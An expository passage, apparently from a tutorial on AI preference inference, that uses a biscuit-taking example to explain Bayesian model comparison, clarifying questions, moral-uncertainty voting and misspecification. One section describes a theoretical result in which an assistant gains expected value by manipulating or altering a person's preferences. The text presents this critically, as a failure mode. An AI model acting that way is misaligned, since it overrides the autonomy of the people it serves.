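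The rates of 0.9 and 0.1 match the record exactly, which might seem suspicious. A more cautious modeller might assume only that Maya has a fixed rate of taking biscuits on each kind of day, with every rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. This flexible model has two adjustable parameters and includes A and B as special cases.

To score it, we average the probability of the record over all the rates it allows. The result is the *marginal likelihood*, the probability a model gives to the data after averaging over its adjustable parameters. For the days when several biscuits remained, it is

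$$\int_0^1 p^9 (1-p)\, dp = \frac{1}{110}$$

The other days give the same figure, so the marginal likelihood of the whole record is $1/110^2$, or about 0.000083. B has no adjustable parameters, so its marginal likelihood is the 0.0015 we already calculated. The record is therefore about 18 times as probable under B as under the flexible model.

With its rates set to 0.9 and 0.1, the flexible model would fit the record exactly as well as B. It scores lower because it spreads its probability over many records that did not occur. Under the uniform prior, Maya is equally likely to take a biscuit on any number of the ten days of each kind, from zero to ten. There are 121 possible pairs of totals for the two kinds of day, so each pair has a probability of 1/121. B gives the actual pair a probability of about 0.15, which is about 18 times as high.

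B could gain this advantage only by making predictions that might have fit the data badly. If Maya had taken a biscuit on six of the days when several remained and four of the days when only one remained, the data would have favoured the flexible model over B by about 66 to 1.

*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) explains the penalty as an *Occam factor*, which is roughly the width of the range of parameter values that remain plausible after the data, divided by the width of the range that was plausible before. Here the factor is about 0.23 for each rate, and multiplying the two gives the 1/18. One of the paper's examples is Mercury's irregular orbit, which astronomers once tried to explain by an undiscovered planet or orbital debris. General relativity could have accounted for hardly any other orbit, so it has a much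 higher marginal likelihood than explanations that could have fitted many.

The same averaging is useful when we don't know how careful someone is. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis give the rationality parameter $\beta$ a prior and score each reward function by how well it explains the behaviour on average over the possible values of $\beta$. A reward function that explains the behaviour only at one precise level of carelessness therefore scores lower than one that explains it equally well at many levels.

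### Predicting choices the model has not seen

We can also test a model by *cross-validation*, which means hiding some of the choices, fitting the model to the rest, and scoring its predictions of the hidden ones. A model that has fitted the noise in the visible choices will predict the hidden ones poorly.

The marginal likelihood is closely related to this test. Before the flexible model has any data, it gives a probability of 1/2 that Maya takes a biscuit. After seeing her take one it gives 2/3, after two it gives 3/4, and so on. If all nine of the days on which she took a biscuit came first, the product of its predictions would be

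$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{2}{3} \times \cdots \times \frac{9}{10} \times \frac{1}{11} = \frac{1}{110}$$

where the last factor is its prediction for the day she left the biscuits alone. Any other order gives the same product. Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, prove a general version of this. The logarithm of the marginal likelihood equals the sum of the average cross-validation scores for every possible number of hidden choices, including the case where all of them are hidden. It therefore includes many predictions based on little or no data.

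The two methods can disagree about a model that starts badly but learns quickly. Suppose another modeller fixes Maya's rates at 0.8 and 0.2, and the assistant watches her for 80 afternoons. She takes a biscuit on 36 of the 40 days when several remain, and on 4 of the 40 when only one does. The marginal likelihood favours the fixed rates over the flexible model by about 3.8 to 1. But if we hide one day at a time and predict it from the others, the flexible model is favoured by about 2.6 to 1. After 80 afternoons it has learned rates close to 0.9 and 0.1, but its marginal likelihood still includes its poor early predictions. If she continues this way until the assistant has watched 200 afternoons in total, the marginal likelihood also favours the flexible model, by about 9 to 1.

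The disagreement can be much worse if the prior is very vague. Fong and Holmes generated 100 points scattered around a line with a slope of 0.5 and compared a flat line with a sloping one. When the prior allowed only moderate slopes, the marginal likelihood correctly favoured the sloping line by about 13 to 1. When the prior made slopes as steep as 100 plausible, the same data favoured the flat line by about 7 to 1, and an even vaguer prior could have increased this error without limit. They suggest training each model on part of the data, such as the first tenth, before scoring it. With this change, the sloping line won under every prior they tried.

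Lotfi and colleagues argue that the marginal likelihood measures how probable the data were under the model before it learned from them, while cross-validation measures how well the model predicts after learning from data. They found that, among neural networks of different designs, a higher marginal likelihood could go with worse predictions. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) describes the debate as far from settled, partly because a high marginal likelihood does guarantee good predictions on new data if the model's Bayesian inference is correct.

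The marginal likelihood seems better for comparing a short list of explicit candidates such as Maya's, because the priors express real assumptions about people. Nobody has meaningful prior beliefs about each of the millions of weights in a neural network, so it makes more sense to judge a network by how well it predicts hidden choices.

### Ten thousand gambles

Researchers have for years compared models of human decision-making by testing how well they predict choices the models haven't seen, mostly choices between gambles. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) suggests that engineers who need to predict or interpret people's decisions could use the results.

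*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes a contest to predict how people would choose in 60 new problems, in which contestants could learn from 210 earlier ones. The winning entry combined machine learning with a psychological model, and a purely psychological entry came a close second. The only entry that used no psychological theory came 16th out of 20. We would have to average the choices of about 24 people to predict another person's choice better than the winner did, and about 15 to do better than the entry without theory.

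Two years later, a much larger experiment favoured machine learning. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected choices between pairs of gambles online. Their public dataset, choices13k, covers about 13,000 problems, and they analysed 9,831 of them in the paper. They trained each model on about 9,000 problems and tested it on the remaining 1,000 or so.

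They used neural networks to find the best formula of each general kind, rather than testing only the formulas that theorists had proposed. *Expected utility theory* multiplies each outcome's probability by its subjective worth, so they let a network learn how worth depends on the amount of money. *Prospect theory* also assumes that people may treat probabilities as larger or smaller than they are, so they let a second network learn that distortion. The least restricted model was a network that could use all the information about both gambles in any way. The table shows how often each model predicted which gamble most people would choose.

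| Model | What it allows | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Subjective worth of money | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | Subjective worth and subjective probability | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | Two versions of each, with the mix depending on both gambles | 84.15% |
| Unrestricted network | Any relationship between the gambles and the choice | 84.81% |

The learned curves resembled those theorists had proposed, but predicted better. The biggest improvement came from allowing the value of one gamble to depend on what the other gamble offered. Peterson and colleagues designed the mixture of theories to capture this dependence in a readable form. One of its two curves for money gives losses extra weight, and one of its two curves for probability exaggerates small chances. If every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other, the model uses a fixed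 probability that people choose the better gamble instead of the curves.

When Peterson and colleagues trained the models on only as much data as earlier experiments had provided, the older psychological theories usually did better. The researchers suggest that a shortage of data may have kept psychologists' theories simple. This is the same trade-off as in Maya's case, where the flexible model needed many afternoons to make up for its lack of initial assumptions.

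Later researchers have looked for more readable formulas in the same data and applied the method to other kinds of choice. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) describes a program that searches through mathematical formulas and keeps the best one at each level of complexity. The search recovered expected utility theory and, at about twice the complexity, prospect theory. The best formula overall was slightly more complex than prospect theory and focused on the advantages each gamble had over the other. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) studied over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 two-player games and again found that a neural network predicted people's choices better than the leading theories.

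But a model that accurately predicts held-out choices from one experiment may not do so for another. Networks trained on choices13k, a dataset of choices made online, predict laboratory choices much less accurately, and vice versa. Over half of the difference disappears if we assume that some online participants were guessing and the others chose more noisily than people in a laboratory. Noise also varies from task to task. *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions* (2025) finds that it depends on the benefits and drawbacks of making an effort. If a model of human choice leaves this out, researchers can mistake a lack of effort for a preference.

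None of these comparisons shows which parts of the winning model represent what people want. The extra weight on losses might reflect how much losing really hurts, or an exaggerated fear that people would be glad to be rid of. Letting one gamble affect the value of another may be reasonable even though it looks irrational, since Sen's dinner guest has a good reason to let the other options affect his choice.

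Explaining a choice in words also doesn't establish whether it reflects a taste or an error. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) trained a small language model to reason about the choices13k problems before predicting what people would choose. Its explanations included "variety seeking", which sounds like a taste, "gambling fallacy", which is an error, and "social norms". The training rewarded explanations that led to good predictions, so it gave no reason to prefer the label "taste" to "error" where both predict the same choice.

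### A tie that watching cannot break

Candidates B and C give the same probability to everything Maya does at the plate, so the Bayes factor between them is 1 however many afternoons the assistant watches. If the assistant started out thinking that B was three times as likely as C, it will always think so. If it started out thinking that A, B and C were equally likely, then after 20 afternoons A has a probability of about 0.03%, and B and C have just under 50% each. Cross-validation also gives a tie between B and C, because they make identical predictions about the held-out days.

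The penalty for flexibility could decide between B and C if we wrote the candidates differently. Suppose we are sure how strictly people follow norms but have no idea how strong Maya's shyness is, so we let C's rate for the last biscuit take any value between 0 and 1. B then beats C by about 4.3 to 1. If we instead fix the strength of the shyness and leave the strength of the norm open, C beats B by the same margin. Either result depends on how much we claim to know about norms and shyness in general, and is only as reliable as that claim.

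We can rank different models' predictions by how well they fit a person's behaviour, but fit can't show which parts of a model describe what the person wants and which describe their mistakes. We should expect this from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that behaviour alone does not reveal preferences.

### What evidence could separate them?

To break the tie, we need a situation in which B and C make different predictions, such as leaving Maya alone with the last biscuit. Suppose C then gives a probability of 0.9 that she takes it, and B still gives 0.1. Each time she leaves it, the odds in favour of B rise by a factor of nine, so they rise by a factor of 81 if she leaves it twice. This assumes that the norm applies in private and that she is shy only when others are present. If the norm only forbids people to *look* greedy, B also predicts that she will take the biscuit, and the Bayes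 factor goes back to 1.

We could also show Maya her own choices and let her reconsider them, as Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) did with choices between lotteries in *When Choices Are Mistakes*. They first offered participants simple rules, such as "if you choose A over B and B over C, you also choose A over C". About 85% of participants wanted a typical rule of this kind to make choices for them. Only about 10% wanted the opposite of such a rule, so they were not just agreeing to everything. The participants then chose between lotteries, often breaking rules they had accepted. When Nielsen and Rehbeck pointed this out, participants changed their lottery choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, gave up the rule in 13%, and left the contradiction as it was in just over a third.

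Nielsen and Rehbeck count the 47% as mistakes, on the assumption that people's reconsidered choices better reflect what they want. The kitchen assistant could similarly ask Maya whether she wants a rule against taking the last biscuit, then remind her of the day she took it. This favours B if she regrets that day and keeps the rule, or C if she says she wishes she took the last biscuit more often. The assistant would still have to assume that she knows what she wants and would admit to being shy.

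Methods of this kind can also contradict each other. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods of detecting mistakes in experiments with over 4,000 people. In a typical task, people chose between a sure amount of money and a chance of winning $30. They took the sure amount 74% of the time, while someone who cared only about average winnings would have taken it half the time. This caution could be a preference or a mistake.

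One method is to check whether people understood their options. When participants correctly filled in a table of the chances and prizes, they took the sure amount 75% of the time, compared with 67% when they made errors. Misunderstanding therefore doesn't seem to explain their caution. But this check works only if researchers ask about everything a person needs to understand. In tasks without risk, where one option was objectively better, the check missed many mistakes.

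Another method treats low confidence as a sign of error, assuming that people who report it think they may have chosen badly. Surprisingly, this method suggested that people were making mistakes when they were *not* cautious. But when Bernheim and colleagues asked people why they lacked confidence, the most common reason was that they couldn't be sure how much they would win.

The remaining method is to look for the same behaviour in a similar task where it must be a mistake. Bernheim and colleagues replaced each gamble with a fixed payment equal to its average value, which participants had to calculate. Participants often chose the wrong payment in the same pattern as with the gambles, which suggests that their caution about gambles was a mistake too. But this assumes the pattern has the same cause in both tasks. With fixed payments, the pattern was much weaker among participants who understood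 that there was no risk, so much of it probably came from confusing the two tasks.

Enke and Graeber (2026) dispute the interpretation of low confidence in their reply, *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"* They repeated the survey and added a question for people who had said they couldn't be sure what they would win. About three quarters answered that this uncertainty made it hard to know which choice was best, rather than that they had only been reporting the uncertainty. They also found, using Peterson and colleagues' data, in which each person faced the same problem five times in a row, that people were more likely to switch between a gamble and a sure amount when the gamble's payoffs varied more.

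This supports their view that risk makes choices harder, but it doesn't show that caution is a mistake. Enke and Graeber suggest that people may have imperfect information about which option is best for them, rather than be making a mistake or have an unusual preference. Maya may likewise never have worked out whether she leaves the last biscuit out of consideration or embarrassment. If so, the answer she gives when asked might not explain her past behaviour.

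Looking for similar behaviour would also be easy in the office. We could see whether Maya hesitates to collect a parcel with her name on it from a crowded front desk. No norm forbids this, so hesitation would suggest that she is shy. But to count it as evidence for C, we would have to assume that whatever makes her hesitate at the desk also stops her at the plate.

### Do language models weigh evidence in this way?

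The comparisons so far assume that someone has written down the candidates and calculated their probabilities. A chatbot that recommends things to a user has to infer the user's preferences without an explicit list of candidates. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can learn to make such inferences according to Bayes' rule.

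In each of five rounds of a flight recommendation task, a model recommends one of three new flights and then learns which one the user prefers. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. Each user has a fixed weight between −1 and 1 for each feature, and always prefers the flight with the highest score, which is the weighted sum of its features. An ideal Bayesian assistant starts with a probability for every possible set of weights, updates these probabilities after each round, and recommends the flight with the highest expected score.

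The researchers compared three versions of Gemma 2, a small open model from Google. One had no extra training, one was trained to predict the flight each user really preferred, and one was trained to copy the ideal assistant's recommendations, including the wrong ones. On new users, the version trained on the ideal assistant agreed with it 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on users' real preferences. The version with no extra training did little better than the 33% expected from guessing.

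The ideal assistant's imperfect recommendations were better training material than correct answers because they always reflect what the evidence supports so far, whereas nobody could work out the correct answer from the evidence in the early rounds. The measure favours the model trained to copy the assistant, since it counts agreement with the assistant rather than with the user, so the errors are also worth examining. When the Bayes-trained model disagreed with the ideal assistant, it gave an average probability of 52% to the assistant's second choice and 17% to its last. For the model trained on correct answers, these figures were 48% and 26%.

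Both trained models passed some simple checks. Changing the order of the earlier rounds made no significant difference, as Bayes' rule requires when the user's preferences are fixed. Replacing one of the user's choices with a random one also made little difference, but replacing three of them reduced agreement with the ideal assistant.

A model could pass these tests without forming anything like a posterior, so Tsvilodub and colleagues also trained simple decoders to read the ideal assistant's beliefs about the user from the model's internal activity. The decoders worked from the middle layers onwards, and worked better on the Bayes-trained model than on the one trained on true answers. The researchers then altered the activity to represent a different belief, for example that the user dislikes long flights, and checked whether the recommendations changed when, and only when, they should.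 The Bayes-trained model scored 77% on this test and the other model scored 52%, where chance is roughly 50%. The model trained on true answers therefore contained information about the user's preferences but made little use of it.

Finally, the researchers calculated the best recommendation directly from the decoded beliefs. This raised the Bayes-trained model's agreement with the ideal assistant by only two percentage points, to 86%, but raised the other model's by nine points, to 78%. The Bayes-trained model was therefore using its beliefs about as well as possible, and most of its remaining errors came from the beliefs. Two other small models gave similar results. The study doesn't show how well much larger models would do, with or without such training.

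The task also leaves out the hardest part of the problem, because the ideal assistant is given the correct human model from the start. Every user in the task has four weights, chooses without error and follows no norms. Suppose a real traveller always picks direct flights because her employer won't pay for any others. The ideal assistant would infer that she dislikes stops, and a language model that copied it perfectly would recommend an expensive direct flight for her holiday.

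## What should a system do when several candidates remain plausible?

The assistant cannot tell from anything Maya does at the plate whether she accepts a norm (Candidate B) or regrets the shyness that holds her back (Candidate C). Suppose it gives each candidate a probability of one half and must decide whether to hand her the last biscuit. Handing it to her is worth +1 if C is right but −3 if B is right, because it pressures her to break a norm she accepts. Leaving it on the plate is worth 0.

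### Four policies for one biscuit

The simplest policy is to act on the most probable candidate as if it were certain. Here the candidates are equally probable, so the assistant would have to choose at random. If the probability of C rose to 51%, the assistant would hand over the biscuit every time, although the average result would be $0.51 \times 1 + 0.49 \times (-3) = -0.96$.

The result of this policy also depends on how finely we divide the candidates. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) discusses the similar problem of how to act when unsure which moral theory is right. In its example, someone is 90% sure of utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most well-being, but divides that 90% equally among ten versions of it and gives the other 10% to egoism. Egoism is then the most probable single theory, so the policy can require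 an act that this person is 90% sure is wrong. Similarly, in Maya's case, if B had a probability of 60% and we split it equally into a norm that applies in private and a norm against looking greedy, C would win with 40%.

A second policy is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is its average value over the candidates, weighted by their probabilities. Handing over the biscuit is worth $\frac{1}{2} \times 1 + \frac{1}{2} \times (-3) = -1$, so the assistant leaves it alone. The assistant would hand it over only if the probability of C were above 75%.

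A system could also use Newberry and Ord's *moral parliament*, in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates negotiate and then vote, and each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes. If the delegates vote without negotiating, Maya gets the biscuit half the time, for an average of −0.5.

Finally, the assistant could ask her. If interrupting her subtracts 0.2 and she answers truthfully, the assistant hands over the biscuit only when C is right, so the expected value of asking is $\frac{1}{2} \times 1 + \frac{1}{2} \times 0 - 0.2 = 0.3$.

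| Policy | What happens to the last biscuit | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the most probable candidate | A coin toss decides | −0.5 |
| Maximise expected value without asking | It stays on the plate | 0 |
| Vote without negotiating | Maya gets it half the time | −0.5 |
| Ask first | Maya gets it if she says she wants it | +0.3 |

Asking is also an option under the other policies. An assistant that maximises expected value will choose it. The parliament will too if its delegates negotiate, because asking is worth 0.8 under C and −0.2 under B, while a coin toss is worth 0.5 under C and −1.5 under B. But an assistant that treats the most probable candidate as certain will never ask, since it assumes it has nothing to learn.

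Policies for handling uncertainty can recommend different choices even when asking is not possible. In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing dinner and divides her credence among four moral views. If she follows the most probable view, at 40%, she must choose the pork pie, the only dish it permits. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she chooses linguine with clams, at 50%. But if harming animals and eating pork are grave wrongs under the views that prohibit them, maximising expected value probably favours the lentil curry, which has only a 30% chance of being permissible.

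### When is a question worth asking?

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn the last row of the table into a general rule for AI assistants. Let $V(b)$ be the expected value of the best action given the assistant's current beliefs $b$, and let $b_y$ be its beliefs after hearing answer $y$. The value of a question $q$ is

$$\mathrm{VoI}(q) = \sum_y P(y \mid q, b)\, V(b_y) - V(b)$$

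The assistant subtracts the penalty for asking each question from that question's value. It asks the question with the highest result, or acts without asking if no result is positive. For Maya, the value of asking is $0.5 - 0 = 0.5$, which exceeds the penalty of 0.2. With these stakes, asking is the best choice whenever the probability of C is between 20% and about 93%.

The answer also has to be informative, and shyness could easily make Maya say "no, thank you" even if she wants one. If the chance that she would admit to wanting the biscuit under C is below 40%, asking is worse than leaving it alone. Asking her in private would help.

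Dong and colleagues had language models estimate the probabilities and generate the possible answers. They tested the rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping, against alternatives that included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's confidence passed a threshold. The rule needed no tuning and did at least as well as the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. A confidence threshold doesn't account for the stakes, so it has to be set separately for guessing an animal and for diagnosing a disease.

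People can also correct an assistant after it acts. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes this possibility in the calculation. If the penalty for Maya having to refuse the biscuit were only 0.3 instead of 3, offering it without asking would be worth 0.35 on average, slightly more than asking first. In a test with ambiguous questions, the paper's assistant asked less when users could correct it. In a simulated kitchen, where users had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk, it satisfied 56–59% of the preferences. A model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models generally asked for less clarification when they reasoned for longer.

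The users in these tests were simulated, and those in the kitchen answered from their true preferences, which Maya may not do. How much a question burdens someone is also hard to determine in advance, because it depends on what else they have to deal with. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one person's attention. In that setting, an agent that searches for missing information itself leaves the person free to help with the other tasks.

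### Comparing different candidates' scores

All these sums assume that +1 under C and −3 under B are in the same units. The choice of units doesn't affect how a single candidate ranks the actions, but it can change the result when we average across candidates. If we multiply only C's scores by four, handing over the biscuit has an expected score of $\frac{1}{2} \times 4 - \frac{1}{2} \times 3 = 0.5$, and the assistant should hand it over if asking isn't worthwhile.

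We can't tell which version of C to use by watching Maya. The Boltzmann formula multiplies every score by $\beta$, so scores four times as large with a quarter of the $\beta$ predict exactly the same behaviour. We could try to set the units using something B and C agree on, such as how much Maya enjoys a cup of coffee. This is reasonable for two accounts of one person's tastes, although it adds another assumption.

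A common unit is much harder to find for moral theories, which may not agree on anything that could serve as one. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, treat each rescaled version of a theory as a separate theory, and argue that we should divide our credence among the versions using intuitions about particular cases and more theoretical arguments. For Maya, this would mean giving each version of C its own prior, which her behaviour could never revise. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) allows designers to rank theories instead, so that a higher-ranked theory always takes priority. Ranking needs no common unit, but it lets a trivial concern under the higher-ranked theory outweigh a disaster under the lower-ranked one.

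### Ethical theories that vote

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, trained agents to act on several ethical theories without assuming a common unit. Each theory $i$ has a *choice-worthiness function* $W_i$, which scores actions and their immediate outcomes much as a reward function does. It also has a credence $c_i$, which the designers set, perhaps from a survey, and which the agent's experience never changes. If the units were comparable, the agent could simply maximise the weighted sum

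$$R(s,a,s') = \sum_i c_i\, W_i(s,a,s')$$

where action $a$ leads from situation $s$ to situation $s'$. This is *maximising expected choiceworthiness*, the moral version of maximising expected value. When the units are not comparable, Ecoffet and Lehman suggest *proportional say*, which means that a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on how large its numbers are.

They tried two voting schemes. In *Nash voting*, a separate learning agent represents each theory and has a budget of votes to spend for or against actions. The votes count in proportion to the theory's credence, and each agent learns to spend them in whatever way best serves its theory. *Variance voting* removes the tactics by calculating the votes directly. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the total score that theory $i$ expects from action $a$ onwards, if the compromise policy makes all the later choices. The system chooses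 the action with the highest value of

$$\sum_i c_i\, \frac{Q_i(s,a) - \mu_i(s)}{\sigma_i}$$

where $\mu_i(s)$ is the theory's average score over the available actions. The spread $\sigma_i$ is the square root of the variance of those scores, averaged over the situations the agent encounters.

The tests were small gridworld versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless someone intervenes. The utilitarian theory counted every harm, while the deontological theory, which judges actions by rules, counted only harms that the agent caused. In the simplest version, the agent could divert the trolley from $X$ people towards one bystander. Under Nash voting, the theory with the higher credence determined the action however large $X$ was, because both voting agents used all their votes. When each episode contained two such dilemmas,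 they sometimes saved votes for the second, so the stakes made some difference. Under variance voting, a larger $X$ always gave the utilitarian theory more influence.

Another version added a compromise:

| Option | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
|---|---|---|
| Push a large man into the trolley's path | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing, so that it hits $X$ people | −$X$ | 0 |

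Diverting the trolley is not the top option under either theory, but it avoids the worst outcome under both. Variance voting chose to divert when the two theories had similar credences. Nash voting almost never did, because the agent for the theory with the higher credence could always secure its preferred option.

Variance voting failed a different test, in which Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" option that scored −300 for the utilitarian theory and −10 for the deontological one. The agent never chose this option, but adding it often changed the decision from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. Variance voting divides each theory's scores by their spread, and the extra option increases the utilitarian spread much more than the deontological one, so it shrinks the utilitarian preference between the other two options. For example, if the agent faces only this dilemma and $X$ is ten,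 it diverts the trolley when the utilitarian credence is above 50%. Adding doomsday raises that threshold to 77%.

Some flaw of this kind is unavoidable. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a voting rule that doesn't use chance can't always both respect unanimous preferences and ignore irrelevant options unless one voter dictates the result. If the kitchen assistant's rule doesn't ignore irrelevant options, whether Maya gets a biscuit could depend on whether a programmer had listed "throw the plate out of the window" among the options.

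If the credence in each theory varies between actions, a system may even choose an action that every theory ranks lower. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, adjust the credences separately for each action, for example because a robot lacks the time to predict one action's consequences reliably. In one of their examples, a firefighting robot must choose between two rooms. One theory scores the left room 1 and the right room 0, and the other scores them 4 and 3, so both favour the left. But the first theory has a credence of 60% for the left room and 13% for the right, which leaves the second with 40% and 87%. The weighted averages are 2.2 for the left room and 2.61 for the right, so the robot goes right.

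Szabo and Modgil think this may be acceptable and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in every group reverses when we combine the groups. But it looks more like a reason to handle unreliable predictions differently. If a robot can't predict what will happen in a room, it can represent that as uncertainty about the outcome without changing how much it trusts the theory.

### Improbable candidates with enormous stakes

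Even if the units are right, maximising expected value can also let a theory with very little credence determine the choice because its scores are so large. An earlier paper, *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023), gives the same robot a credence of 99% in utilitarianism and 1% in deontology. One person has collapsed in the right-hand room, and there is a 50% chance that four people are in the left-hand one. Utilitarianism scores the left room −1 and the right room −2, while deontology scores them −10,000 and −1,000. The expected scores are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot goes right, even though the left room scores higher under utilitarianism.

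*Fanaticism* occurs when an improbable theory with huge stakes determines the decision. Szabo and colleagues call a method $k$-fanatical if, whatever theories and options we start with, we can add theories with a total credence of at most $k$ that determine the ranking by themselves. They prove that maximising expected choiceworthiness is $k$-fanatical for every $k$, however small. The same is true of judging each option by the lowest score any theory gives it.

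Two remedies for fanaticism come from statistics. A *trimmed mean* discards up to a fixed share of the credence, say 10%, from the highest and lowest scores for each option, then averages the rest. This prevents theories from dominating the result with extreme scores if their total credence is no more than that share. Choosing the option with the highest median score prevents fanaticism completely, but it lets a theory with a credence of 51% decide everything, however high the stakes are for the other theories.

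Infinite stakes create an even worse problem. MacAskill and his co-authors imagine Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99% sure of utilitarianism but gives 1% credence to a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong, so maximizing expected choiceworthiness forbids the lie. In practice, the rule would give him no guidance, because he should also give some credence to a theory on which *not* saving the lives is infinitely wrong, and the sum is then undefined.

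They mainly reply that the same problem arises with uncertainty about facts, such as a tiny chance of an infinitely good heaven, so whatever solves it there will probably solve it here. They also suggest that an absolute prohibition may only rank options, without specifying how much worse one is than another. Doug could then combine the rankings with a points system in which no theory can give an option infinite points. Or he could give some credence to a scale on which lying is equally bad under both theories, rather than one on which saving a life is equally good under both. Saving lives then has so much value under utilitarianism that he should lie, even if this version has only a ninety-ninth of the credence he gives the prohibition.

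But giving weight to an improbable candidate with high stakes is not always fanatical. Suppose there is a 1% chance that Maya has a severe nut allergy and doesn't know the biscuits contain nuts. The trimmed mean would discard this possibility along with the robot's deontology, even though it is an excellent reason not to give her a biscuit. Trimming therefore seems safer for disagreements about moral theories than for uncertainty about facts, but a candidate model of a person usually includes both moral and factual assumptions.

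### Changing the person instead

So far we have assumed that the assistant cannot change Maya. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a system that can also change people, for instance through manipulative advertising, drugs or, in the extreme, brain surgery. They say that the system *overrides* a person's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her behaviour serves that function badly.

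In their model, the system can leave the person alone or make her pursue a new reward function $R^a$ of its choice. It is nearly certain that her original reward function $R$ still describes what she wants. But it gives a small probability $\epsilon$ to a "twisted" reward function, which is the same as $R$ if it leaves her alone and the same as $R^a$ if it changes her. If $\pi^a$ is the policy that best serves $R^a$, changing her has an expected value of

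$$\epsilon\, V^{*}_{R^a} + (1-\epsilon)\, V^{\pi^a}_{R}$$

The first term is the most anyone could achieve under the new scores, and the second is how well her new behaviour serves her original wants. The system can make the first term large by choosing wants that are very easy to satisfy.

For example, suppose Maya's wants are so hard to satisfy that she can score at most 10 out of 100. The assistant could change her into someone who cares above all about plain crackers, which the office always has. She would then score 100 by her new wants and perhaps 9 by her old ones. If $\epsilon$, the weight on her new wants, is 2%, changing her has an expected score of $0.02 \times 100 + 0.98 \times 9 = 10.82$, which is more than the 10 from leaving her alone. This resembles fanaticism, except that the assistant itself chooses how much is at stake under the improbable candidate.

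We could prevent this by ruling out any reward function that the system itself put in place. But Armstrong and Mindermann show that if the person is not fully rational, the system gains even when $\epsilon$ is zero, because it can make her pursue her existing wants perfectly. Under Candidate C, it would remove Maya's shyness by whatever method worked.

Both results assume that $R$ gives the same scores whether or not the assistant has changed Maya, so $R$ can't reflect any objection she has to being changed. Most people would object, and a reward function that included this objection would penalize overriding her. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their model doesn't yet capture ideas such as mental integrity and self-determination. Asking Maya would help only if the assistant asked before it changed her, since afterwards she would truthfully say that she loves crackers.

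## What goes wrong when the right candidate is missing?

Weighing candidates carefully does not help if they are all wrong. Suppose Maya leaves the last biscuit for her colleague Tom, who takes his break late (Candidate D), and not because she is shy or accepts a rule about last biscuits. Of the ten afternoons when only one biscuit remained, she left it on the nine when Tom was in the office and took it on the one when he was out.

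Under D, Maya takes the last biscuit with probability 0.1 when Tom is in and 0.9 when he is out. B and D therefore make the same predictions for 19 of the 20 afternoons. On the other afternoon, D gives what she did a probability of 0.9 and B gives it 0.1, so the evidence would favour D over B by 9 to 1. But D is not on the list, so A, B and C share all the probability, and B and C together get about 99.97% of it. This is *misspecification*, which occurs when no candidate in the hypothesis space matches the person. A posterior only measures how much support a candidate has relative to the others on the list, so the 99.97% does not mean that B or C is almost certainly right.

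Checking how well B fits the data would not reveal the problem. B predicts that Maya takes the last biscuit one day in ten, and she took it once in ten days, which is the most likely number under B. The assistant could compare her one exception with Tom's diary, but there is a one in ten chance that it would fall on his only day out by coincidence. The flexible model doesn't help either, because it allows any rate for last-biscuit days but assumes the rate is the same whether or not Tom is in.

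Asking Maya if she wants the last biscuit could make things worse. With Tom in the office, she says no. The assistant expected a yes under C, so it becomes almost certain of B. It then offers the biscuit to the whole room, which seems considerate under B, and somebody else eats Tom's biscuit.

The error shows only when Tom goes away. Suppose one biscuit is left on each of six afternoons during his holiday, and Maya takes it every time. The probability of this is one in a million under both B and C, and 1.6% under A. The table shows the posteriors if all the listed candidates start out equally likely.

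| Candidate | D missing, 20 afternoons | D missing, 26 afternoons | D listed, 20 afternoons | D listed, 26 afternoons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (indifferent) | 0.03% | 83% | under 0.01% | under 0.001% |
| B (norm) | 49.98% | 8% | 9% | under 0.001% |
| C (shyness) | 49.98% | 8% | 9% | under 0.001% |
| D (saves it for Tom) | – | – | 82% | over 99.999% |

Without D, the assistant ends up 83% sure that Maya is indifferent to biscuits, even though she has just eaten six in a row. B is also wrong overall, but its assumption that she likes them is correct.

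### How much harm does a slightly wrong human model do?

D is missing because the list leaves out something Maya cares about. A list can also include the right reward function but pair it with a slightly wrong human model. Nobody has a perfect human model, so it matters a great deal whether small errors in it cause only small errors in the inferred reward function.

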